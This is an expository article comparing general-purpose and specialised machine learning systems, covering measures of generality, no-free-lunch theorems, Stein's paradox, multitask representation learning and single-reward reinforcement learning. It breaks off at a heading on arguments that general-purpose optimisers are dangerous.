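# General-purpose or specialised systems as the aim of machine learning research

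## What counts as general or specialised, and how generality became a goal

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of engineers writing every rule by hand. The resulting programs differ widely in scope. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude can debug a program, translate a letter from Portuguese and plan a house move, without a separate system for each task. Researchers disagree about which kind of system the field should try to build, and some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "general".

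A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs and measure of success. In chess, for example, the inputs are board positions and success means winning. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as medicine or board games. An objective is the quantity that training, or a system's own planning, is meant to raise or lower, such as the share of games won. A specialised system is one that engineers built or adapted for one task or a few related ones, while a general-purpose system is one that users can apply to a wide range of tasks in many domains.

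In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) formally defines a task as having four parts: a state (such as the current game), a function that produces situations from that state, a function that scores each response and returns feedback, and a rule that then updates the state. This definition does not settle where one task ends and another begins. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give the example of a language model, a network that predicts the next fragment of a text, translating messages on a social media platform. Its job can be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the model looks broader or narrower accordingly. Any count of tasks therefore depends on how they are described.

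### Optimisers

An optimiser searches among possible actions or designs for ones that do well on some objective. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an optimiser for a single game. A general-purpose optimiser searches for effective ways to reach whatever objective it has, across many domains.

That idea owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who proposed on 28 October 2008 that intelligence is efficient optimisation across domains. The summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* defines efficiency as a system's optimisation power divided by the resources it needed, or by the earlier optimisation that went into making it.

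On this account, a system shows more optimisation power when a smaller share of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, and each halving of that share counts as one bit. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, offered a test case in which a program must output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings qualify (all zeros and all ones), so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. If the digits must instead play as a pleasant song, far more strings qualify and success counts as fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first problem, and the second is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first only looks easy because a person spots the short program at once, and that a searcher trying strings at random would find it the harder of the two. He also granted that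 it is more natural to speak of optimisation when a system does well on several problems than on one.

The division by resources holds up less well. When the economist Robin Hanson pressed him on it, Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving", a reminder to pay attention to resources. He added that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. "General-purpose optimiser" therefore describes a kind of system, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a given system is one.

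"General-purpose optimiser" is also a narrower term than "general-purpose system". A chatbot that translates a letter in one pass does little searching. If a user gives the same model a broken program and lets it try repairs, run the tests and keep whatever works, the model and this trial-and-error process together come much closer to a general-purpose optimiser. The objective of that search (passing the tests) may differ from the model's training objective (predicting text).

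### Ways to measure generality

The simplest measure of generality is the number of tasks a system can perform. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards calling a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, regardless of what happens inside it. A big company employs accountants and sales staff, but it is specialised in this sense if it offers the public one well-specified service. They prefer this measure to one that weights uses by revenue. They report that OpenAI and Microsoft, in a leaked document, treated a system as general once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that standard, Google's advertising algorithms would probably be more general than any language model.

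A count of this kind covers what a system can do now but not what it could learn to do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use that distinction as one of two axes for classifying existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The other axis is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They favour definitions based on learning because these provide a measure, the speed at which a system picks up a new task, whereas definitions based on current abilities need an ever-growing list of tests. They reject "anything at all" as infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about how learners compare across all possible problems.

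"Anything at all" is nonetheless close to the scope of the best-known mathematical measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that takes everything observed and done so far and returns the next action. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that takes each of the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$.

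The remaining factor is a weight that halves with each extra bit in $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter needed some unequal weighting because the set is infinite, and they chose this one to reward agents that prefer simple explanations of what they see. The weighted total is $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence.

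Surprisingly, Deep Blue scores lower on this measure than a very crude learner that Legg and Hutter describe. Deep Blue collects a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment carries little weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. The crude learner keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, picks the best-looking action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments. The formula is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Researchers can approximate it, but the measure as defined is unsuitable for scoring real systems directly, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

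Chollet wanted a measure researchers could use, and he objected to measuring skill alone. With unlimited training data or enough hand-coded knowledge, engineers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like without making it able to handle anything new. He proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its priors (the knowledge it started with), its experience (the practice it had) and the difficulty of generalising from that practice to the test. In his formal set-up, the system practises on a task, receives scores and feedback, and writes a "skill program" for that task. Practice then stops, and the frozen skill program, rather than the system itself, is tested on new situations. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks they could not have known in advance, the one that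 ends up more skilled is the more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet also differs from Legg and Hutter on scope. He regards human intelligence as specialised and proposes measuring machines only on tasks within human experience. He published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, to go with his definition. The puzzles require no schooling or language, only basic notions that people seem to be born with, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

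These measures can rate the same large language model differently. If users can ask it for anything through a chat window, it is extremely general by a count of requests. If they use an interface that only returns the next fragment of text, it performs one task by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' count, and they use this case to show that a specialised system can have trillions of internal parameters. Chollet's measure would lower the model's score for the immense body of text it was trained on. Legg and Hutter's formula would ignore that text, since it includes only the rewards the finished agent collects. All of these results are valid, since a user choosing a tool has good reason to care about the count, while a scientist asking whether a machine will cope with unforeseen problems has good reason to care about the efficiency.

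### Breadth, capability and autonomy

How many tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them and how far it acts without a person approving its steps. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished all three in their 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, the framework grades the performance of both narrow and general systems from "emerging" to "superhuman", and treats autonomy as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact. "Competent" means the median of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" the 99th. Under this framework, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, is a virtuoso narrow system, while the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were general but only emerging, roughly at the level of an unskilled person.

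The framework has only two degrees of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found that too coarse and proposed a scale from one task (1) through a family of related tasks (2) and several different domains (3) to every cognitive task humans can do (5). They use it alongside scales for autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can handle, and efficacy, which combines how much the system affects its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. They study agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, and they scored four examples.

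| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four, since in the right circumstances it drives with no person at the wheel, but it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 is broad, but it is only "emerging" in skill on the Levels of AGI scale and depends on a person to start each task and check the result. The numbers are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, and no column measures capability separately, because their generality scale already requires "mastery" of the tasks it counts.

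They also stress that a score applies to a system in a particular setup. Tools, memory or internet access can turn the same underlying model into a very different agent. Autonomy in particular depends partly on what the people deploying a model choose, so an argument about broad systems does not automatically apply to self-directed ones.

### How training makes a system broad or narrow

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Engineers commonly hide part of an example and train the network to fill it in. Given "I really enjoyed reading your...", the network should rate "book" or "article" as more likely than "coffee". Because the hidden text is itself the answer, nobody has to label the data by hand, and the network can learn from far more material than people could annotate. The example sentence comes from *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*,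 a chapter in the 2021 report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100).

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can turn a broad model into a specialist, for instance in reading legal contracts, with a small fraction of the examples that training from scratch would take. It can also broaden a model's use, as when developers train a text predictor on examples of many kinds of request so that it follows instructions in general.

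Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, without needing example answers. The system acts, often in a simulated environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. AlphaGo's reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Developers usually define the reward for one domain at a time, so the method tends to produce specialised systems unless they supply many different environments or a reward that applies in any environment, such as one for encountering something new.

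### How generality became the aim

Both aims are as old as the field. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine might acquire skills much as a child does, and in 1959 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on a "General Problem-Solving Program" at the RAND Corporation. Their General Problem Solver used a method that was not tied to any one subject. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. It could handle logic exercises and puzzles, but was of little use on problems whose states and steps nobody could write down precisely.

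Researchers then turned to writing human knowledge into programs. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined AI by the performance of tasks that would require intelligence in a person. According to Chollet, this outlook led many researchers to believe that enough hand-written rules and databases would solve the problem of intelligence. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were the commercial product of this approach. Each held human specialists' rules of thumb for one area, such as diagnosing bacterial infections, and was useless outside it. Chollet recounts that learning had such low standing that AI textbooks often left it out until the mid-1980s.

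When machine learning returned, research at first still focused on specialised systems. Research groups competed to build the best system for each shared test with a single score, such as the ImageNet competition in image recognition. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, won many of these contests in the 2010s, one task at a time. DeepMind built AlphaGo with a general method, as AI100 observed, but the finished program could only play Go. AlphaFold, from the same period, used an architecture and a training set that its makers chose for proteins.

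Meanwhile a small group had named the older ambition "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can work wherever a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. The book's definition made autonomy part of generality by requiring "autonomous self-control" along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. Some later definitions, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems", also require autonomy.

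Large pretrained models turned generality from a marginal ambition into a central one for the industry. In 2021 AI100 reported that all state-of-the-art applications were still narrow, but that pretrained language models looked like a promising route to something broader. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and people used it for both translation and programming, though its makers had not designed it specifically for either.

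The leading systems of late 2026 are descended from those models. Companies pretrain them on very large datasets, fine-tune them, train them further with reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so that they can carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. Burnell and colleagues, writing in March 2026, advise testing the whole system, including its tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They propose comparing each system with a broad sample of adults on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting a profile of scores instead of a single total. They expect systems to score far above most people on some faculties and below the median on others. They found that good tests were still largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

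Breadth of use is what these systems have most clearly achieved. Boris Kriuk distinguishes it from adaptation in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a self-published book by an independent author and so a weaker authority than the research papers. Kriuk grants that large models cover an extraordinary range of tasks, but notes that people still choose the prompts, fine-tuning data and settings for each new task, and that a large network doesn't turn into a simple decision tree when one would suit the problem better. Whether such a system already counts as AGI depends on the definition, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite authors who declared in print, in 2023 and again in 2026, that it does.

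## Theorems on whether one learner can serve many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues reject "anything at all" as a goal for AI, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. Other theorems seem to favour breadth, since they give conditions under which learning several tasks together beats learning each one alone. The mathematics on both sides is sound, but people dispute whether real tasks meet the conditions.

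### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved a family of results known as the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert's 1996 version concerns supervised learning, in which a program is given some inputs with their correct labels and must predict the labels of unseen inputs. He proved that if every possible labelling is equally likely, all learning rules have the same average accuracy on the unseen inputs. For yes-or-no labels, that average is 50%, no better than chance.

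If all labellings of the inputs are equally likely, no learner can predict an unseen label better than chance, as a small example shows. Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, and each is labelled "yes" or "no", giving eight equally likely labellings. A learner sees that A and B are both "yes" and has to guess C. Two labellings fit what it has seen: yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. These are still equally likely, so either guess is right half the time. The same holds for any other pair of labels for A and B, so a rule that copies the labels seen so far, a rule that contradicts them and a rule that ignores them all score 50%. More data would not help, because even with a million inputs and all but one of the labels known, two equally likely labellings would still fit.

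Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. A problem here is a function $f$ that gives every candidate solution a cost, and an algorithm $a$ is any rule that looks at the candidates tried so far and picks a new one. After $m$ tries the algorithm has a list of costs, $d_m^y$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

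The sum runs over every possible problem, so each list of costs turns up equally often whichever algorithm does the searching. Averaged over all possible landscapes, climbing is no better than descending as a way to find the highest point, and neither beats picking points at random. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must do worse, on average, on the rest.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a version that makes no assumption about how likely each problem is. They showed that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, even though another learner would get everything right. This is less serious than it sounds, because that task may never come up in practice.

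### Why real problems can escape it

Wolpert and Macready showed that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it will face, and they used this to explain why ordinary search methods work in practice. They did not conclude that good general methods are impossible.

In the three-input case, even a mild departure from equally likely labellings is enough to make some learners more accurate than others. Suppose that yes-yes-yes and no-no-no each have probability 1/4, and the other six labellings each have probability 1/12. A learner that sees two matching labels should now guess that the third matches too, and it will be right three times in four. When the two labels differ, it can still do no better than chance. The two labels match two-thirds of the time, so the learner's overall accuracy is 2/3, while the rule that guesses the opposite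 label whenever the two match has an accuracy of 1/3.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which candidates get which costs in any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. One example is finding a prize that is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Moving the prize to another box gives another problem in the set, and any order of opening the boxes takes two tries on average.

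Sets closed under permutation are rare. On three candidates with two possible costs there are 8 problems, which form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of those are closed. With ten candidates, 2,047 sets are closed, out of a total with more than 300 digits. Igel and Toussaint add that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. In planning a delivery route, for instance, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the length only a little. Shuffling the lengths among the routes at random would destroy that regularity, and the result would no longer be a delivery problem. The theorem also depends on the set of candidates being finite. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), no-free-lunch results for functions on the real numbers fail except in a few extreme cases of little practical importance.

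None of this identifies what real problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose that it is compressibility. They measure this by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the same quantity Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. Almost no random data have a short program. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, and each further bit halves that bound. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, in which there is nothing to learn.

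Real labels, unlike random ones, can be compressed, and a trained classifier can be used to show this. A million yes-or-no labels take a million bits to write down directly. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% each time, a standard coding method needs about 0.15 bits per label, or 152,000 bits in all, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. If that description takes 100,000 bits, the total is about a quarter of the original size, which random labels would essentially never allow. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of a range of tabular and image datasets this way, and rejected with very high confidence the hypothesis that the image labels were random.

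A learner that favours simple explanations should then do well across many domains, including ones its designers never considered. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Engineers designed these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in a table have no such relation. The networks still classified the data well. The researchers also used the compressed size of each network to prove an upper limit on its error on new data, and this limit was close to the error they measured.

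Language models also favour simple sequences, as Goldblum and colleagues report. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out broadly useful learning methods. It is less relevant to the choice between general and specialised systems, because Goldblum and colleagues trained a fresh network for each table, so predicting clicks and predicting delays would take two separate networks. Their definition of "a single learner" even includes a procedure that picks a specialised model for each problem, so a learner can be general in their sense although every model it delivers may be specialised.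 They calculate that if such a procedure tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and chose the best, the chosen model's score on those examples would overstate its true accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99%.

Compressible data isn't always learnable. The output of a good cipher has a short description (the program and its key) but looks like noise to a learner without the key. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer spends bounded computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

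### The theorem as an argument for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable and to explain why specialised systems outperform general ones.

The no-free-lunch theorem is a valid objection to "everything computable" only if every problem counts equally. No system can beat the others on an unweighted average of all possible problems, because all systems have the same average. But Legg and Hutter's measure, which Goldfeder and colleagues list among the infeasible definitions, gives simpler environments more weight, so agents can score differently on it, as Deep Blue and the crude learner did. Goldfeder and colleagues may still be right that no real machine could score highly on this measure, but they need a reason other than the theorem.

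The theorem doesn't support specialists either. On the average that Wolpert and Macready considered, a specialist performs the same as every other method, including random search. An algorithm that succeeds on some problems must fail on others. If the failures are all on patternless problems that nobody cares about, one method could be good at protein folding, translation and chess without contradicting any theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that performance gains require assumptions about the kind of problem, but an assumption such as "simple explanations are more likely" covers a great many kinds.

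Their other argument is about resources, though they present it as a reframing of the same point. If a developer divides a finite amount of energy $E$ among $N$ tasks, each task gets $E/N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. A rival who spends $E$ on a few tasks should do better on those. But this is a separate argument, because Wolpert and Macready counted only how many different candidates an algorithm tries and explicitly excluded measures such as running time from their results.

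The energy argument is also better than the one from no free lunch, since real developers have limited budgets. Goldfeder and colleagues support it with results on planning, where even simplified versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case. They infer that there is no reason to expect competence across arbitrary environments to take little computation, and that an agent built for a restricted set of environments can avoid the worst cases. Dividing the energy by $N$, however, assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. If learning French grammar also helps with Spanish, the same energy improves both. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and they warn of negative transfer when the tasks compete (a later section covers the measurements). So how much a system loses by covering more tasks depends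 on how much the tasks share, which neither no free lunch nor the energy argument can determine.

### Stein's paradox

In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein found that it can pay to combine tasks even when they share nothing at all. Suppose you want to estimate several unrelated quantities, such as the weight of a parcel, the temperature of a lake and the length of a bridge. You have one noisy measurement of each, and the noise is equally large in all of them once you have chosen suitable units. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that for three or more quantities some other method has a lower total expected squared error, whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula for one:

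$$\hat{\theta}_i = \left(1 - \frac{(p-2)\,\sigma^2}{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_p^2}\right) x_i$$

Here $p$ is the number of quantities, $x_i$ is the measurement of quantity $i$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the new estimate. The bracket is the same for every quantity, and it usually shrinks all the measurements towards zero by the same proportion. The method works because noise makes the sum of the squared measurements exceed the sum of the squared true values by $p\sigma^2$ on average, so the measurements as a group tend to lie too far from zero. One measurement is not enough to work out by how much, but the whole collection gives a usable estimate.

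With a variance of 1, measuring each quantity alone gives a total expected squared error of $p$. The James-Stein estimates bring it down to

$$p - (p-2)^2 \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{x_1^2 + \dots + x_p^2}\right]$$

If there are ten quantities and all the true values are zero, the expectation is 1/8. The total error is then 10 − 64/8 = 2, compared with 10 for separate estimates. If every true value is 10 instead, the measurements are so large that the formula hardly shrinks them, and the total error only falls to about 9.94. You can shrink towards any values you choose in advance, not just zero, and this reduces the error a lot when those values are near the truth.

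El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the paradox as the strongest statistical argument against their own case for specialisation, and suggest that it may partly explain why language models improve when developers train them on more data of all sorts. Their wording overstates the result, however. They divide the data into subsets, one per task, and write as if the general estimator had a lower expected error than the specialised one on each subset. The guarantee covers only the total. A single task can get worse, as happens when nine of the ten true values are zero and the tenth is 10:

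| True values | Expected squared error | Separate estimates | James-Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are 0 | Total | 10 | 2 |
| Nine are 0, one is 10 | Each of the nine | 1 | 0.86 |
| Nine are 0, one is 10 | The tenth | 1 | 1.7 |
| Nine are 0, one is 10 | Total | 10 | 9.4 |

The formula makes the estimates of the nine small quantities slightly more accurate, but it makes the estimate of the unusual one much less accurate by pulling it towards a value far from the true one. A company with ten products may still prefer a general system because its total error is lower, but a hospital that uses only the tenth product would be better off with a specialised one.

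Adding up the errors also assumes that they are comparable. If one task is grading tumours and another is recommending films, a total that treats a unit of error in each as equally bad is of little use. The theorem behind Stein's paradox concerns averages of noisy measurements with a known noise level. Training a neural network on web data is very different, so the paradox is only an analogy for why large models improve with varied data.

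El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise two objections of their own. One is that the result concerns information and leaves out the computation required. An estimator that uses all the data may need far more resources than one that uses a small part, and they point to science, where researchers have organised themselves into specialised communities. The objection is similar to Goldfeder and colleagues' energy argument. It doesn't apply to James and Stein's formula, which takes a few lines of arithmetic, but it is a serious one for a network that must process trillions of words.

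Their more serious objection is that the theorem assumes that people contribute honest data. When a system learns from everyone's data together, a malicious user who contributes to one part can affect the results for all. They give the example of recommendation systems, which predict what you will like from the behaviour of similar users. These systems have given fake accounts enormous influence over what billions of people see each day. The James-Stein formula resists crude attacks of this kind. If someone replaces one of the ten measurements with a million, the bracket moves to almost exactly 1, and the other nine estimates lose only the benefit of pooling. Many methods of learning from pooled data lack this protection. Pooling also threatens privacy, because a system that has access to several datasets can combine them to identify people who were anonymous in each.

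### Sharing a representation

Stein's result needs no connection between the tasks, so the gains are small unless the true values lie near the chosen point. The gains can be larger when the tasks have something in common. A network that recognises handwritten letters must handle variation in slant, size and stroke thickness, whichever letter it has to identify. If one part of the network learns to do that for all the letters, the part specific to each letter can be small. The shared part, called a representation, turns the raw input into a short list of useful features.

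Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked out how much data this saves. The learner faces $n$ tasks drawn from an "environment" of related tasks. It must fit $W$ adjustable numbers in the shared part and roughly $k$ more for each task, one per feature. Baxter proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

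$$k + \frac{W}{n}$$

The tasks share the examples needed to learn the common part, but each task must supply all the examples for its own part. If the shared part has 10,000 adjustable numbers and produces 20 features, a single task needs about 10,020 examples, ignoring constant factors. With 100 tasks, each needs about 120, for a total of 12,000 instead of the million or so needed to learn them separately. With 10,000 tasks, each needs about 21, close to the 20 that a learner would need if it were given the right features at the start.

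An upper limit of this kind doesn't by itself prove that sharing helps, because learning the tasks separately might also need less data than its own upper limit suggests. Baxter pointed this out and proved a nearly matching lower limit for tasks with yes-or-no answers. The saving also depends on how much of the design is shared. If there is no shared part to learn, $W$ is zero and extra tasks don't reduce the number of examples needed per task. That number falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of tasks when nearly everything is shared.

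Features that work on enough training tasks should also work on new tasks from the same environment, but the theory guarantees this only when the number of training tasks is roughly proportional to $W$. In an experiment that Baxter reports, he and Peter Bartlett trained features on 400 Japanese characters and then used them successfully on about 2,600 characters the network had never seen. The features had several hundred thousand adjustable numbers, so the guarantee would have required far more than 400 tasks. Learning can evidently succeed with far fewer tasks than the guarantee requires, which makes it a poor guide to how many a developer needs.

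Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, tightened the analysis and asked when sharing is worth the trouble. In their main example each input is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and each task is to say on which side of a flat boundary the point lies. The boundaries differ from task to task, but only $K$ directions in the space matter for any of them. With $T$ training tasks and $n$ examples of each, the guarantee for a new task depends mainly on

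$$K\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The left-hand term accounts for the error in finding the directions that matter, and it disappears as the number of tasks grows. What remains depends on $K$ but not on $d$. A learner that takes each task alone can't remove the dependence on $d$ in this way. Maurer and colleagues quote a lower limit on the error of a large class of such learners, those whose results don't depend on the choice of coordinates. With 1,000 dimensions and 100 examples, their error rate is at least 28%, with 95% confidence, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

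The proven advantage requires $K$ to be much smaller than $n$, $n$ to be much smaller than $d$, and the number of tasks, $T$, to be very large. $T$ should be well above $K^2 d$, which is 100,000 for ten relevant directions in 1,000 dimensions. If the data themselves have only about $K$ dimensions, Maurer and colleagues conclude that learning the tasks together "isn't worth the extra computational labour".

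*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network learned to predict rewards from images of handwritten digits. It was trained on ten tasks, each with a different digit as the most rewarding. Although the network was not trained to identify digits, the internal features shared across the tasks separated all ten clearly, and a linear layer on top of them identified digits with over 95% accuracy. Training on one task alone produced a much less distinct pattern.

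These results are the best theoretical support for broad training, but they share some weaknesses as evidence about real systems. Like Stein's result, they concern the average over tasks. Baxter notes that a low average "does not rule out really bad performance on some tasks", although it limits how common such tasks are. If the learned features allow an average error of 2%, at most one task in ten can have an error of 20% or more.

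The results also assume that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, but a chatbot's users can ask for kinds of things its developers didn't train it on. In reinforcement learning, according to *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers usually need additional assumptions to prove that a representation learned on some tasks will help with another.

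The most important limitation of the bound by Maurer and colleagues is that it compares the learner only with the best predictors that use a single shared representation. If two tasks need incompatible features and the shared part is too small to hold both, even the best shared representation is bad, and the bound does not count that loss. It can therefore guarantee that a learner will do nearly as well as the best shared representation allows, but not that the tasks should share one.

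### One reward number for many objectives

The results so far take each task's measure of success as given. A system that acts in the world must also trade off objectives, and reinforcement learning normally does this by adding them up into a single reward. Whether one number is enough has been in dispute since 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough". "Reward is enough" proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence could arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. No theorem supports this hypothesis, but some of the replies to it rest on theorems.

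*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from Silver and colleagues in which a single narrow objective produces broad abilities. An agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects would have reason to learn to classify pebbles, find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues also held that a single reward can represent many goals through a weighted combination, and that a method for the general problem will handle special cases such as multiple objectives.

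Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise. A self-driving car, for example, might have three ways of driving, each scored out of ten for speed and for energy saved. One scores 10 and 0, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced style scores 4 and 4. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced style gets a weighted score of 4, and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will therefore never choose the balanced style, even if its passengers would much prefer it to scoring 0 on either measure. Choosing between the extremes at random would average 5 on both measures, but every trip would still score 0 on one of them.

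This theorem applies only to weighted sums, though, and there are other ways to combine scores into a single number. For example, the car's designer could set the reward for each trip to the lower of its two scores. The balanced style would then earn 4 and the others 0.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", which no single number can represent in general. That is true when the scores can take any value on a continuous scale. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, 101 times the safety score plus the speed score ranks all outcomes correctly when they are certain. When outcomes depend on chance, a large gain in speed can outweigh a tiny added risk to safety under this formula, which a strict priority would forbid.

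Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals does not depend on the shape of the formula. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn about all of them while acting on its current priorities. If the priorities change, it can switch almost immediately. An agent that receives only the total has to learn again, because it cannot tell how much each objective contributed. This is a practical reason to keep the objectives separate in a general-purpose system, whose users will want different things on different days. Vamplew and colleagues add that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so the method for several rewards is more general.

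Separate rewards have a mathematical drawback, however. When each agent in a finite game maximises a single reward, the game always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (possibly involving chance) from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Vamplew and colleagues note that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed when each agent has several objectives. They take this as evidence that the multi-objective problem is fundamentally different, but it also means that designers could not rely on an equilibrium existing.

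The two sides agree more about what is possible than their papers' titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for an agent to gain knowledge, imitate and develop some form of language. They grant that such an agent might develop separate internal drives, since evolution selects for reproduction alone and has produced animals with hunger, thirst, pain and attachment. But they argue that designers who can specify several objectives directly have no reason to wait for an agent to discover them. They also argue that a single reward makes a powerful agent more dangerous, which is part of the wider case against general-purpose optimisers. Even if the right reward exists, somebody has to specify it. Describing a squirrel as maximising its survival doesn't explain how to build a reward that makes a machine behave like a squirrel.

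## Theoretical arguments that general-purpose optimisers are dangerous

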